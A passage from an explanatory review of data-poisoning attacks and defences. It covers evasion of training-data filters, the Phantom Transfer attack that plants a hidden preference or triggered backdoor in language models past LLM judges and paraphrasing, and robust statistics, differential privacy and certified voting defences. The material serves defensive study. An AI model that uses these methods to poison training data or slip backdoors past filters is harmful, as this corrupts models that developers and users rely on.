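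They also found that stronger regularisation generally increased the damage when the learner used the centroid filter. A strongly regularised model can't fit both the clean data and the poison, so it fits the clean data less well. Demontis and colleagues had found the opposite for attacks on unfiltered classifiers. A learner therefore can't rely on regularisation in place of a better filter.

The attacker's knowledge mattered most for the loss filter. When the learner used a loss function the attacker didn't expect, or stopped training after one pass over the data, the loss filter prevented much of the damage. The attacks remained effective against the other four filters. The poisoned emails were only lists of word counts, and a person reading them might have noticed they made no sense.

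### Poison inside the normal scatter

Regression has no classes, so filters usually look for samples far from the fitted line. The attack in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* balances damage against the risk of detection by maximising

a × (loss on clean data) − (1 − a) × (detection risk)

where the attacker chooses a between 0 and 1. The detection risk is lowest for samples about one standard deviation above or below the line that fits the clean data, and it grows quickly further out. With a = 1, the attacker ignores the risk and produces obvious outliers. Lower values of a move the poison into the normal scatter of the clean data.

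One defence, TRIM, repeatedly selects the samples that fit the current line best and refits the line to them. In a small artificial example, TRIM failed once more than about 24% of the training set was poison, even though it was given the exact number of poisoned samples. By that point the line had moved so far towards the poison that clean samples had the larger errors. A filter that removes the samples with the largest errors then discards clean samples and keeps poison, so it can do worse than no filter at all.

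On four real datasets, including house prices and loan interest rates, some defences helped only while less than about 15% of the data was poison, even when the attacker made no effort to hide it. When the attacker put most of the weight on hiding the poison (a = 0.1), most of the defences made the model worse. However, hidden poison also does less damage to an undefended model, so a filter can help somewhat by forcing the attacker to hide the poison.

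The paper also proposes a filter called BayesClean, which discards samples that fall outside a range around the model's prediction. The range widens when the data are inconsistent, and the learner doesn't need to know how many samples are poisoned. BayesClean did better than most of the other defences when more than 20–30% of the data was poisoned. The attack was not designed to evade BayesClean, so an adaptive attacker might do better.

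### A preference that survives filtering

Filtering text for language models is harder still, because the learner may not know which feature of the text is harmful. In the Phantom Transfer attack, Draganov and colleagues told a language model to love a certain person, country or religion, and had it write short answers to ordinary requests. They removed every answer that mentioned the target or showed any detectable fondness for it. The remaining answers looked harmless, such as one that explained an API as "A software intermediary." Models fine-tuned on these answers still often named the target when asked for their favourite leader, country or religion, while models fine-tuned on clean answers almost never did.

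The eleven data-level defences tested included random removal of 10% of the samples as a control. One used a language model as a judge, which was given the target and an exact description of how the attack worked. In another, a language model paraphrased every answer. A third used a classifier trained on real poisoned samples for the same four targets. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 Mini named the target after fine-tuning on the filtered data.

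| Target | Random removal | Informed judge | Paraphrasing | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 66% | 46% | 32% | 34% |
| Ronald Reagan | 78% | 68% | 24% | 56% |
| Stalin | 59% | 55% | 22% | 0% |
| United Kingdom | 36% | 32% | 52% | 36% |

Each figure comes from about 50 questions, so differences of ten points could be due to chance. Paraphrasing clearly helped for three of the four targets but never removed the preference entirely. It helped less with the larger GPT-4.1, which still named the target 44% to 60% of the time for every target except Stalin. Word-frequency filters and four methods for finding unusual samples in a model's internal representation did not stop the attack either.

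The informed judge never flagged more than 6% of the poisoned answers, about the same share as it would flag in clean data. The preference may not depend on anything a reader would recognise as praise. In a related experiment, Draganov and colleagues created the training data by changing the first model's internal activations instead of its instructions. These answers praised the target openly but passed on the preference less effectively. One possible explanation is that during pretraining, models pick up common associations between a target and subtle patterns of wording.

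Filtering was especially difficult in these experiments because in most of them every sample was poisoned. Removing 6% of such a dataset leaves 94% of the poison, and a method that looks for a small unusual group has no clean majority to compare it with. A second version of the attack, in which half of the 50,000 samples were poisoned, planted a preference that appeared only in response to certain triggers. Neither the informed judge nor paraphrasing stopped it. Because the attack depends on the poisoned share of the data, an outsider who can add only a few samples could not use it in this form. It is a more realistic threat when a learner buys a whole fine-tuning dataset from one supplier.

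Harmless-looking data can do more than plant a preference. Draganov and colleagues cite earlier work in which such datasets made models broadly misaligned.

### Why filters are still worth using

Filters stop many attacks. None of the existing attacks that Koh and colleagues tested got past their five filters, because the attacks' designers had not accounted for filtering. The judge and the word-frequency filter that failed against Phantom Transfer both found every poisoned sample in a standard backdoor attack that used a made-up trigger word. An informed judge also found every poisoned sample in two attacks that hid information in the wording of harmless answers.

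Filters also make attacks harder. A single extreme sample can ruin a linear model trained without a filter, but an attacker facing one needs many samples, a good estimate of the clean data and a way to search the feasible set. The computation may not be much of an obstacle, however. The fastest attack by Koh and colleagues took only 27 seconds on an ordinary processor to reach 17% error on Enron, while an older type of attack took almost five hours.

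A filter that discards 5% of every class also removes many clean samples, including rare ones that the model may need. An attacker could even place poison so that the filter discards especially useful clean samples. Koh and colleagues mention this possibility but do not test it.

### Trusted samples

A learner with some trusted samples can fit the filter to them instead of to the poisoned data. On MNIST-1-7 at ε = 0.3, the error was at most 4% when the learner knew the true centroids and 40% when it had to estimate them from the poisoned data. The distance between the true centroid and one estimated from m trusted samples shrinks roughly as 1/√m, and the attacker cannot increase it. In the regression experiments, a defence called DUTI, which checks the training data against a small trusted set, also did well on all but one dataset.

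Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, used a much smaller trusted set that also contained known poison. On CIFAR-10, they gave the learner 22 verified images: two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two poisoned ones. A network trained on a different collection of photographs turns each image into a list of numbers, and the filter compares every training image with the 22 verified ones. Write s_j for the similarity to verified image j, and let g_j be 1 if that image is poisoned and 0 if it is clean. The filter computes

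ĝ = Σ exp(τ s_j) g_j / Σ exp(τ s_j)

and removes the image if ĝ is at least 0.5. The number τ determines how much the most similar images dominate. For example, suppose an image is equally similar to both poisoned references and equally similar to all twenty clean ones. The poisoned references must then make up for being outnumbered ten to one. With τ = 13, this takes a similarity that is higher by ln(10)/13, or about 0.18.

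Han and colleagues tested this filter on feature collision, bullseye polytope and gradient matching, each with 500 poisoned images among 50,000. The filter found at least 480 of them on average while removing fewer than 1,000 images in total. Gradient matching succeeded in 75–100% of trials without a defence and in at most 5% with the filter. EPIC, a defence that needs no verified images, reduced the success rate almost as much but discarded more than 19,000 images. Accuracy still fell by up to five points with the new filter.

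The results on clean-label backdoors were weaker. Four attacks that had worked on about 90% or more of triggered images still worked on 13%, 27%, 34% and 46% of them. Han and colleagues did not test adaptive attacks, but they suggest that an attacker could make the poisoned images less similar to one another, though this might make each one less effective.

The two known poisoned images are also hard to get. In a study that Han and colleagues cite, professional inspectors missed more than 86% of poisoned images that had altered pixels but correct labels. In the same study, a single poisoned image among 100 supposedly clean ones made one detector perform worse than chance. Confirmed poison would most likely come from an investigation after an attack, so this kind of filter may be better suited to cleaning up a dataset than to preventing the first attack.

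The learner can also create poisoned examples and train a detector on them. In *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness*, Gupta and Passerone (2026) trained detectors on images they had altered with known attacks, and they suggest adding a detector for each new attack. Such detectors can help against familiar attacks, but the learner has to know about an attack before building a detector for it.

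### Provenance records

Provenance records show where each sample came from and who has handled it since. They let a learner filter by source instead of by appearance, which could help when poisoned text looks exactly like clean text. Draganov and colleagues recommend combining provenance with checks on whole datasets and audits of the trained model. If a supplier turns out to be malicious, the learner can remove everything it supplied without identifying the poisoned samples. The learner can also cap how much of the training set any one supplier provides, which directly limits the share that a single attacker can poison.

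The image hashes that Carlini and colleagues recommended are a simple form of provenance check. They prove that an image has not changed since someone made the index, but not that it was harmless then. Provenance records are most useful for datasets bought from a few known suppliers. They are much less useful for a crawl of the open web, where a record may show only a page's address, and one page can contain text from many strangers.

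## Training rules that limit the pull of any one sample

A learner that cannot tell which samples are poisoned can still train in a way that gives no small group of samples much control over the model. Statisticians have worked on this since the 1960s, mostly with accidental errors in mind. In their standard description, Huber's contamination model, each sample comes from the clean source P with probability 1 − β and from some arbitrary source Q with probability β:

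(1 − β)P + βQ

Huber's model is close to the poisoning game in which the attacker only adds samples, with β = ε/(1 + ε), except that Huber's attacker chooses Q without seeing the clean samples. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) surveys methods that also work against a stronger attacker, who inspects the clean samples and replaces a share β of them.

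### The median and the trimmed mean

Three false readings of 1,000 each moved the mean of 100 sensor readings from 10 to 38.8. The median of all 103 readings is the 52nd smallest clean one, which is typically about 10.04 if the clean readings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The median would be the same if the false readings were a billion each, because it depends only on how many readings lie on each side of it. To push it beyond the highest clean reading, the attacker needs at least as many false readings as there are clean ones.

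The trimmed mean drops an equal number of readings from each end and averages the rest. Dropping three from each end removes all the false readings along with the three lowest clean ones, and gives about 10.07. To choose how many to drop, the learner needs an upper limit on the number of false readings. The median doesn't require this limit, but it is a poor estimate of the mean when the clean data are lopsided, as incomes are.

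### Why many dimensions are harder

An obvious way to extend the median to a long list of numbers, such as a model's parameters or an image's pixels, is to take the median of each number separately. Suppose 10% of the samples are poisoned and the attacker makes every number in them very high. Each median then moves up by only about 0.14 standard deviations, but these errors add up across the list. With d numbers, the total distance is 0.14 × √d, which is 14 for d = 10,000.

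Discarding distant samples first does not solve this. With 10,000 independent features, clean samples typically lie about √10,000 = 100 standard deviations from their centre, because they differ from it a little in every feature. An attacker can put the poison at the same distance, all in one direction. No sample then looks unusually far away, but if 10% of the samples are poison, the mean moves by about 10 standard deviations.

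The Tukey median, which uses the data's projections in every direction, avoids the √d error. But it is NP-hard to compute, and the known efficient approximations get less accurate as the dimension grows. Until 2016, no known efficient method could keep the error independent of d, even when estimating the mean of a Gaussian.

### The spectral filter

The 2016 paper *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* solved this problem by looking for poisoned samples that pull in the same direction. In the last example, the clean samples have a variance of 1 along the attacker's chosen direction, and the poison lies 100 away. The combined data has a variance of about 900 along that direction, which makes the direction easy to detect.

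In general, to move the mean by Δ, a share β of the samples must lie on average Δ/β away in the direction of the shift. They add about β × (Δ/β)² = Δ²/β to the variance there. With β = 0.1, a shift of 1 adds 10 to a variance that should be 1. A shift of 0.1 adds only 0.1 and may go unnoticed, but it also does little harm. The filter uses this relationship as follows:

1. Compute the mean of the data and find the direction in which their variance is largest.
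2. If that variance is about what clean data would have, return the mean.
3. Otherwise, remove the samples that lie furthest out in that direction and go back to step 1.

Some poison survives, but poison scattered in random directions mostly cancels out. If the clean data have thin tails and a known variance, the final error is at most a constant times β√ln(1/β), whatever the dimension. If the learner knows only that the variance is at most σ² in every direction, the error is of order σ√β. For β = 1% and σ = 1, the two expressions are about 0.02 and 0.1.

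Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2017), in *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical*, found that a direct implementation of their filter often removed no outliers because its thresholds were too loose. They adjusted the thresholds until the filter discarded about a share β of the data, which requires an estimate of β. With 10% poison and 100 to 400 features, the error was then almost the same as that of the mean of the clean samples alone. The errors of simpler methods grew with the number of features.

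### Filtering gradients with Sever

Gradient descent moves a model's parameters along the average of the samples' gradients, so a learner can defend training by replacing that average with a robust one. Running the filter at every step is slow. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, run it only after training has finished:

1. Train the model as usual.
2. Compute the gradient of each sample's loss at the fitted parameters, and subtract the average gradient.
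3. Find the direction in which these gradients vary most, and score each sample by the square of its gradient's component in that direction.
4. Remove the samples with the highest scores, retrain, and repeat.

If the poison has moved the model, the gradients of the poisoned samples must cancel those of the clean samples at the fitted parameters, as in the steering attacks described earlier. When 5% of the data is poisoned, the average poisoned gradient must be 19 times as long as the average clean one and point the opposite way. Such gradients produce a large variance in one direction.

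Sever's proof assumes that the variance of the clean gradients is at most σ² in every direction, at every setting of the model's parameters. With probability at least 90%, Sever then finds parameters at which the average clean gradient has length at most order σ√ε, a bound that does not depend on the number of parameters. If the loss is convex, the clean loss at those parameters is close to its minimum. For a neural network, the bound shows only that the clean loss is nearly flat there, and the model may still be poor.

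On a drug-discovery dataset with 410 features and 10% poison, Sever had a squared error of 1.42, compared with 1.51 to 2.33 for other defences and 1.23 for the clean model. The spam test used the Enron emails and attack software that Koh and colleagues had written to get past filters on training data. With 1% poison, the error under Sever was at most 7.4%, compared with at least 13.4% for the other defences and 3% without poison.

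At ε = 0.03, however, 6 of 48 attacks raised the error much more, to as high as 13.5%. In these attacks, the model at first classified some of the poisoned samples correctly, so they had no gradient and a score of zero. After Sever removed the rest of the poison, the retrained model misclassified them and their scores jumped. A third round of filtering reduced the error to 7.4% or less. The experimenters used the true ε to choose how many samples to remove, but a real learner would have to guess it.

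Diakonikolas and colleagues also note that even clean gradients on real data often vary a lot in a few directions. Poison that shifts the gradient along one of those directions would be harder to find.

### Refitting with TRIM

TRIM, the regression defence that failed against well-hidden poison in the last section, comes from *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018). The learner has N samples and assumes that n of them are clean:

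1. Fit a model to n samples chosen at random.
2. Find the n samples, out of all N, that this model predicts best.
3. Refit the model to those n samples, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until the loss stops falling.

The procedure always ends, because each round lowers the loss and there are finitely many ways to choose n samples. It may end at a choice that no single step improves, even though a better choice exists.

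For the best possible choice there is a guarantee with a short proof. Suppose the attacker added εn samples to n clean ones, and let L be the average loss of the clean model on the clean data. The n clean samples are themselves one possible choice, with a total loss of nL, so the best choice has a total loss of at most nL. At least (1 − ε)n of the samples in it are clean. The average loss on those is therefore at most

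nL / ((1 − ε)n) = L/(1 − ε)

which is 1.25L for ε = 20%. The bound needs no assumption about how the attacker made the poison. However, it says nothing about the other εn clean samples, and the model could be badly wrong on all of them. That matters if they belong to one group of people.

The paper tested TRIM on house prices, loan interest rates and doses of the blood thinner warfarin. Without a defence, 20% poison changed the predicted dose by at least 139% for half the patients. TRIM kept the squared error within 1% of the clean model's on all three datasets, and took about 0.02 seconds. Older robust methods did much worse. One, which reduces the weight of large errors, had more than three times the error of an undefended model on house prices, because the poison lay close to the clean data.

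TRIM was given the true number of poisoned samples. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) tested it with estimates of ε from 0 to 10% and found that the test error rose when the estimate was too low or too high.

### Clipping and noise

A learner can also keep every sample and limit how far each one moves the model. In differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), the learner shortens any gradient longer than a limit C:

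gᵢ′ = gᵢ × min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖)

The learner then averages the clipped gradients over a batch of samples, adds random noise, and takes a training step. With a clipping threshold of C = 1, a poisoned gradient of length 50 counts for no more than a clean one of length 1. Clipping preserves a gradient's direction, so many poisoned samples that push the model the same way can still add up. The noise is meant to mask their remaining influence.

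*On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* tested DP-SGD and a close variant against several attacks. In the experiments, poisoned gradients were usually longer than clean ones and pointed in different directions, and the paper calls any defence that reduces these differences gradient shaping. For a linear classifier of clothing photographs with random false labels (ε = 0.4), clipping cut the relative loss of accuracy from 2.8% to 1.1%. Clipping did not help against the optimised attack by Steinhardt and colleagues, and a tight clipping limit raised the loss from 17.8% to 21.7%. That attack used many copies of just three points, which the model learned before the clean data.

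Clipping's effect on targeted attacks depended on how many poisoned samples the attacker could use. When the model was retrained with a single clean-label poisoned sample, tight clipping lowered the attack's success rate from 47% to 9% on a dataset of shopping records. When the attacker could use several samples, clipping alone raised the average number needed from about one to more than five but left the success rate above 94%. Adding enough noise to bring the success rate down to 7% reduced the model's accuracy by three quarters, partly because clean gradients shrink during training while the noise stays the same size.

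### What differential privacy guarantees

With enough noise, the learner gets a guarantee as well as a practical defence. Differential privacy compares two training sets that differ in one sample. Training is private with parameter ρ if, for every set S of possible models,

Pr[model in S, trained on one set] ≤ e^ρ × Pr[model in S, trained on the other]

The probabilities come from the random noise in training, which the attacker cannot predict. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, turned this into a bound on poisoning. An attacker who changes k samples can do so one at a time, and each change multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ρ. After k changes the factor is at most

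e^(kρ)

S can be the set of models that contain a certain backdoor or mislabel a certain photograph, so the bound covers every goal an attacker might have. But it weakens exponentially with k. The table shows the highest probability the attacker could reach if clean training produces the model they want with a probability of 0.01%.

| Samples changed | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.011% | 0.027% |
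| 5 | 0.016% | 1.5% |
| 10 | 0.027% | no limit |
| 50 | 1.5% | no limit |
| 100 | no limit | no limit |

In this example, ρ would have to be below 0.037 for the bound to be informative about the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used, and a smaller ρ requires more noise.

DP-SGD satisfies a weaker definition, which adds a small number δ to the right-hand side of the inequality. After k changes, the added term is δ(e^(kρ) − 1)/(e^ρ − 1), which also grows exponentially with k. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) gets tighter bounds by using every pair of ρ and δ that the training satisfies, instead of one. Its experiments are on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10.

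Actual attacks may do much less damage than the bound allows. Ma and colleagues designed attacks against private learners that worked when the attacker could change enough samples, but the damage was well below the bound. It is unclear how much of that gap comes from a loose bound and how much from weak attacks. The gradient-shaping experiments used too little noise for a meaningful guarantee.

### Large language models

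Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025), in *Amulet*, used DP-SGD to fine-tune the language model Llama-3.2-3B to classify text. With 67 poisoned samples, DP-SGD cut a backdoor's success rate from 98.9% to 2.0%, but with 3,367 it no longer limited the attack. This fits the theory, in which protection depends on how many samples the attacker controls.

Developers can also pretrain a whole model with differential privacy, as Google did with the one-billion-parameter model described in *VaultGemma* (2025). The paper acknowledges that such models are still less capable than ordinary ones. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) measured part of the difference by scoring how much of each model's writing was factually correct. On AI topics, VaultGemma scored 43%, compared with 52% for Gemma3-1B, an ordinary model of the same size. On science topics, the scores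 were 40% and 50%. Privacy may not explain the whole gap, since Google trained VaultGemma on the training mixture of the older Gemma 2.

Sever is harder to scale. It needs a gradient for every sample, and each gradient has as many entries as the model has parameters. For a million samples and a billion parameters, that is 10¹⁵ numbers, and the learner also has to retrain after each round. More basically, a large network can fit both clean and poisoned samples. Once it has learned a backdoor, the poisoned samples have almost no gradient, like the hidden spam in the Enron experiment.

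*GradSentry* (2026) instead uses gradients to filter fine-tuning data for language models. For each sample, it computes the gradient of the model's output layer, a matrix whose singular values measure the gradient's strength in different directions. This strength is spread more evenly in poisoned samples than in clean ones, where a few directions dominate. The paper tested the filter on three question-answering datasets against an attacker who knew the scoring method and how the learner sets the threshold. The filter removed every poisoned sample and reduced the backdoors' success rate on triggered inputs to zero, from between 66% and nearly 100%. On one dataset, more than 40% of the samples it removed were clean, though the model's accuracy did not fall. The attacker had to keep the original trigger and response, so a less restricted attacker might do better.

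### Rare but genuine samples

All these methods also limit the influence of unusual clean data. Diakonikolas and colleagues tested their filter on genetic data from 1,387 Europeans, which form a rough map of Europe when plotted along the two directions of greatest variance. Added noise destroyed the map, and the filter largely restored it. But the filter also removed many of the people from Eastern Europe and Turkey. The dataset had only four people from Turkey, so they looked like outliers.

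Removing unusual samples sometimes improves a model by moving it away from the clean model, the one trained on the clean data alone. With small amounts of poison, Sever's model for drug discovery did better than the clean model, apparently because the clean data contained some natural outliers. In one test on house prices, TRIM's error was 6% below the clean model's.

The guarantee of differential privacy directly implies that a model loses rare information. Suppose only five documents state some fact, and a model trained without them would give it with a probability of 0.01%. With ρ = 0.1, adding the documents can raise this to at most 0.016%, the same limit that would apply if they were poisoned. A model can learn the fact reliably only if enough documents contain it, and the bound doesn't stop an attacker who can plant that many.

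Some methods try to help minority groups by finding samples that seem to come from groups on which the model performs poorly, then training a model that does better on those samples. *Like Oil and Water* (2025) found that these methods cannot reliably tell genuine minority samples from poison, so they may strengthen an attack that a poisoning defence would have weakened.

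## Proofs that the poisoned and clean models agree

A per-prediction certificate proves that no attack within a stated budget could have changed the model's prediction for a particular input. A bound on the average loss, like the one for filtered data, is little help to someone whose loan application a model rejects, because that person cares about one prediction.

A certificate proves that the prediction agrees with the clean model's, which may be wrong. If the clean model would reject a good application, the poisoned one will too. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, call a prediction "certified stable" if no allowed attack can change it, and "certified correct" if it also matches the true label. Researchers usually report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs with certified correct predictions at a given budget. This measure assumes the attacker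 can use the whole budget on each input separately, so a single attack might not be able to cause all the failures the measure allows for.

### Splitting the data and taking a vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, get certificates from a vote among many models:

1. Compute a hash of each training sample, a number that depends only on that sample, and use it to assign the sample to one of k parts.
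2. Train a separate model on each part.
3. Give a new input to all k models and output the class with the most votes.

For images, the hash was the sum of the pixel values. With the hash, adding or removing a sample changes only one part, and so at most one vote. If the learner instead assigned samples to parts in order of arrival, one extra sample at the start would move every later sample to a different part. Training must also be deterministic, so Levine and Feizi sorted the samples in each part and fixed the random seeds.

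Suppose 50 models split 35 to 15. Each change to the data can move at most one vote from the winner to the runner-up. After nine changes the vote is at worst 26 to 24, so the prediction stays the same. A tenth change could produce a tie, which the tie-breaking rule would decide. In general, to find how many changes it can certify against, the learner takes the vote gap between the top two classes, subtracts one if the runner-up would win a tie, then halves the result and rounds down.

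Replacing a sample counts as two changes, because the old sample may leave one part while the new one enters another. A certificate for nine changes therefore covers any four replacements.

The learner can compute this certificate from a poisoned training set. If the poisoned data give a vote of 35 to 15 and the attacker made at most nine changes, undoing those changes could not alter the result, so the clean data would have given the same answer. The learner only needs a correct upper limit on the number of changes. The proof also works for inputs that contain a trigger. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that voting therefore protects against backdoors, as long as the trigger would not work on a model trained on clean data.

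### The price of small training sets

With k models, no certificate can exceed k/2 changes. More parts allow larger certificates but leave each model with less data. Levine and Feizi reported these results:

| Data | Parts | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes certified for half the test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
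| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |

Digits are easy enough to classify that 3,000 models trained on about 20 images each still vote well. On CIFAR-10, splitting the training set into 1,000 parts leaves about 50 photographs per model, and the vote is wrong more than half the time.

The guarantee compares the vote with the one the same procedure would have produced from clean data, not with an ordinary network trained on all the clean data. In the experiments by Lu and colleagues, an ordinary ResNet-18 classified 95% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. The 50-part vote gets 70% right, so the two must disagree on at least about a quarter of the images, even without poisoning.

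Some of this loss may be unavoidable. The *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if the best learner needs about m clean samples to predict accurately, a learner trained on N samples can tolerate at most on the order of N/m poisoned ones. If this is true, voting comes within a constant factor of the best possible defence, as long as each model learns from as few samples as possible. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gets stronger certificates by using each sample to train several models.

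The loss of accuracy is much smaller if the attacker can change only labels. All the models can then learn useful features from the whole set of unlabelled images, and each needs labels only from its own part. With 1,000 parts, this version classified 89% of CIFAR-10 images correctly and certified half of them against 392 flipped labels.

Splitting the training data works worst when there is little of it. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) studied networks that classify the points of a graph using the links between them. When the data was split into more than about 30 parts, the plain vote was less accurate than a network that ignored the links. The paper's method restored much of the accuracy. But when the attacker could change both labels and links, the method could use only about 10 parts, and it certified hardly any predictions against even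 one change.

### How many flips a model can take

The voting certificate assumes that one poisoned sample is enough to change a model's vote, which is often too pessimistic. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates how many labels an attacker would have to flip to change each vote. It then finds the set of votes that would change the result with the fewest flips.

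This is easy for one kind of strongly regularised classifier. With two classes, its score for an input x is

score(x) = Σ yᵢ Q(x, xᵢ)

where Q measures the similarity between x and a training input. The attacker's best strategy is to flip the labels that contribute most to the score. Suppose four labels contribute 5, 4, 3 and −1, for a total of 11. Flipping the first lowers the score to 1, and flipping the second as well lowers it to −7. The attacker needs two flips, so the learner can certify the prediction against one.

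On CIFAR-10, a related classifier that split the data into 10 parts had certificates against at least 219 label flips for half of the images it classified correctly, compared with 173 flips with 1,000 parts. A single classifier trained on all the data still had some certified accuracy at 1,000 flips, or 2% of the labels, while Levine and Feizi's vote had none beyond 500. Splitting the data can therefore lose robustness that a single model already has.

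These certificates cover only label flips, assume the image features are clean, and are exact only for infinitely wide networks. The network in the CIFAR-10 experiments had no non-linear step, so it amounted to a linear classifier on those features.

### Certificates for generated text

A language model generates its answer one token at a time, so changing one token changes the input for all the later predictions. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) have all the models vote on each token before any of them predicts the next one. The certificate for a passage is the smallest of its tokens' certificates.

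This is stricter than most users need, since an attack that only changes the first word of an answer from "You" to "To" may do no harm. Ghitu and Wicker therefore also certify that a particular harmful output cannot appear. Suppose 20 models cast 12 votes for token A, 6 for B and 2 for C. Changing four votes can put B ahead of A, but it takes five for C to tie with A and six for C to win. If only C is harmful, the learner can certify a larger budget.

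Their largest experiment used 50,000 examples of an AI agent choosing a software tool. They split the examples into 500 parts and fine-tuned a copy of a 1-billion-parameter model on each. For the median test request, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the agent call a different valid tool. This is close to the maximum for 500 models, so nearly all of them must have agreed. The models' vote picked the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning.

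Each answer took 150 seconds instead of 0.3, because a single graphics processor ran the 500 models one after another. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made answers about six times faster but lowered the median certificate to 163 examples and the accuracy to 54%.

Certificates for open-ended text are much shorter. Ghitu and Wicker fine-tuned 20 models on human preferences between pairs of answers. On average, the plain vote certified about the first six tokens of an answer against one change to the preference data, and less than one token against nine changes. In practice, the vote also resisted attacks much larger than those it could certify against. When 10% of the preference data was poisoned, an attack meant to insert a chosen subject into answers succeeded up to 49% of the time against a single model, but at most 6% of the time against the vote.

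*Tuning without Peeking* (2025) adjusts a language model in rounds using preferences from many users. It bounds the probability that poisoned preferences change the final model at all, so its guarantee covers the whole model instead of one answer. The number of preferences an attacker must control in each round grows with the square root of the number of users, so with a hundred times as many users, the attacker would need ten times as many.

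### Adding noise to the training data

Randomized smoothing adds noise to the training data instead of splitting it into parts. In *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues, 2020), the learner considers flipping each training label with probability q and training a classifier on the result. The smoothed model outputs the class that such a classifier is most likely to predict. An attacker who flips a few labels barely changes these probabilities, because the noise flips many labels anyway.

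Let p be the probability that the winning class comes out under this noise. With two classes, an attacker who flips r labels cannot change the answer as long as

r ≤ ln(1/(4p(1 − p))) / (2(1 − 2q) ln((1 − q)/q))

For p = 0.99, the certificate allows 4 flips when q = 0.3 and 80 flips when q = 0.45. But classifiers learn less from noisier labels, so p usually falls as q rises. If p fell to 0.6 at q = 0.45, the certificate would allow only one flip.

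The main difference from voting is that p often can't be calculated exactly. With neural networks, the learner would have to train on randomly sampled noisy datasets and estimate p from the results, so the certificate would hold only with high probability. Rosenfeld and colleagues avoided this by using linear classifiers on fixed features, for which they could bound p mathematically. Their certificates therefore hold with certainty, and computing them takes little more time than ordinary classification. According to Levine and Feizi, these certificates covered 175 flips for half the CIFAR-10 test images, fewer than half as many as the label-only vote covered.

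Smoothing protects only against the same kind of change as the noise it adds. Smoothing with random label flips gives no guarantee against added samples. Smoothing with pixel noise can give a guarantee against altered images, but Levine and Feizi report that the largest such guarantee for a training set of 13,007 digit images allowed a total change of only about two pixels across the whole set. As with voting, the guarantee is relative to the model that the same method would produce from clean data.

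### Enclosing every possible training run

Voting and smoothing both replace the learner's usual model. Abstract Gradient Training, the method of Sosnin and colleagues, keeps a single model and ordinary gradient descent. For each parameter, it computes a range that contains every value the parameter could reach under any attack within the budget. The method assumes that the starting parameters and the order of the samples are fixed, so each range begins as a single point. Every training step then has three parts:

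1. Work out the range of each sample's gradient, given the current ranges of the parameters.
2. Combine these into a range for the average gradient, assuming that the attacker's n samples do as much as they can.
3. Update the parameter ranges.

After training, the learner can certify a prediction if every model within the final ranges gives the same answer.

If the attacker can replace samples with anything, the replacements' gradients can be arbitrarily large, so training has to clip every entry of every gradient to between −κ and κ. Suppose a batch has 100 samples, each with a gradient of 0.2 for some parameter, and κ = 1. By replacing two samples, the attacker can bring the average anywhere between 0.176 and 0.216. With a step size of 0.1, the parameter can then end up anywhere in a range 0.004 wide. At the next step, the gradients of the clean samples are uncertain too, because they depend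 on the parameter.

The ranges are often wider than necessary because the method assumes the worst case for each parameter separately, and a single attack usually cannot cause all of those worst cases at once. The method also assumes that the attacker can poison n samples in every batch. Certificates are therefore most useful with large batches and few passes over the data.

Sosnin and colleagues measured this looseness on a model with 10 parameters, trained on 128 samples, one of which the attacker could mislabel. The fast method took 2.2 seconds and gave ranges with a total width of 340. An exact calculation took 54 minutes and gave a total width of 15.

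On handwritten digits, the fast method computed certificates against label flips in a few seconds, while the vote of 3,000 models took about 20 hours. But the vote gave stronger guarantees at every budget tested. In another experiment, Sosnin and colleagues fine-tuned the last layer of a small network on retinal scans, using batches of 6,000. It took about 600 mislabelled scans per batch to reduce the certified accuracy to the network's accuracy before fine-tuning.

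A variant of the method covers only the removal of samples and gives the narrowest ranges. Sosnin and colleagues proposed it for cases where customers ask a company to delete their data, but it also suits a learner who suspects that someone has added up to n samples. The clean data are then the training set without those samples, so if no removal of n or fewer samples can change a prediction, the clean model must make the same prediction.

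### Exact answers for very small models

*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* avoids this looseness by writing the attacker's choices, every training step and the final test as one optimisation problem. The solver tracks the damage done by the best attack found so far and an upper limit on the damage any attack could do. When the two are equal, the learner knows exactly how much damage the worst attack can do. If the solver runs out of time first, the upper limit is still a valid certificate.

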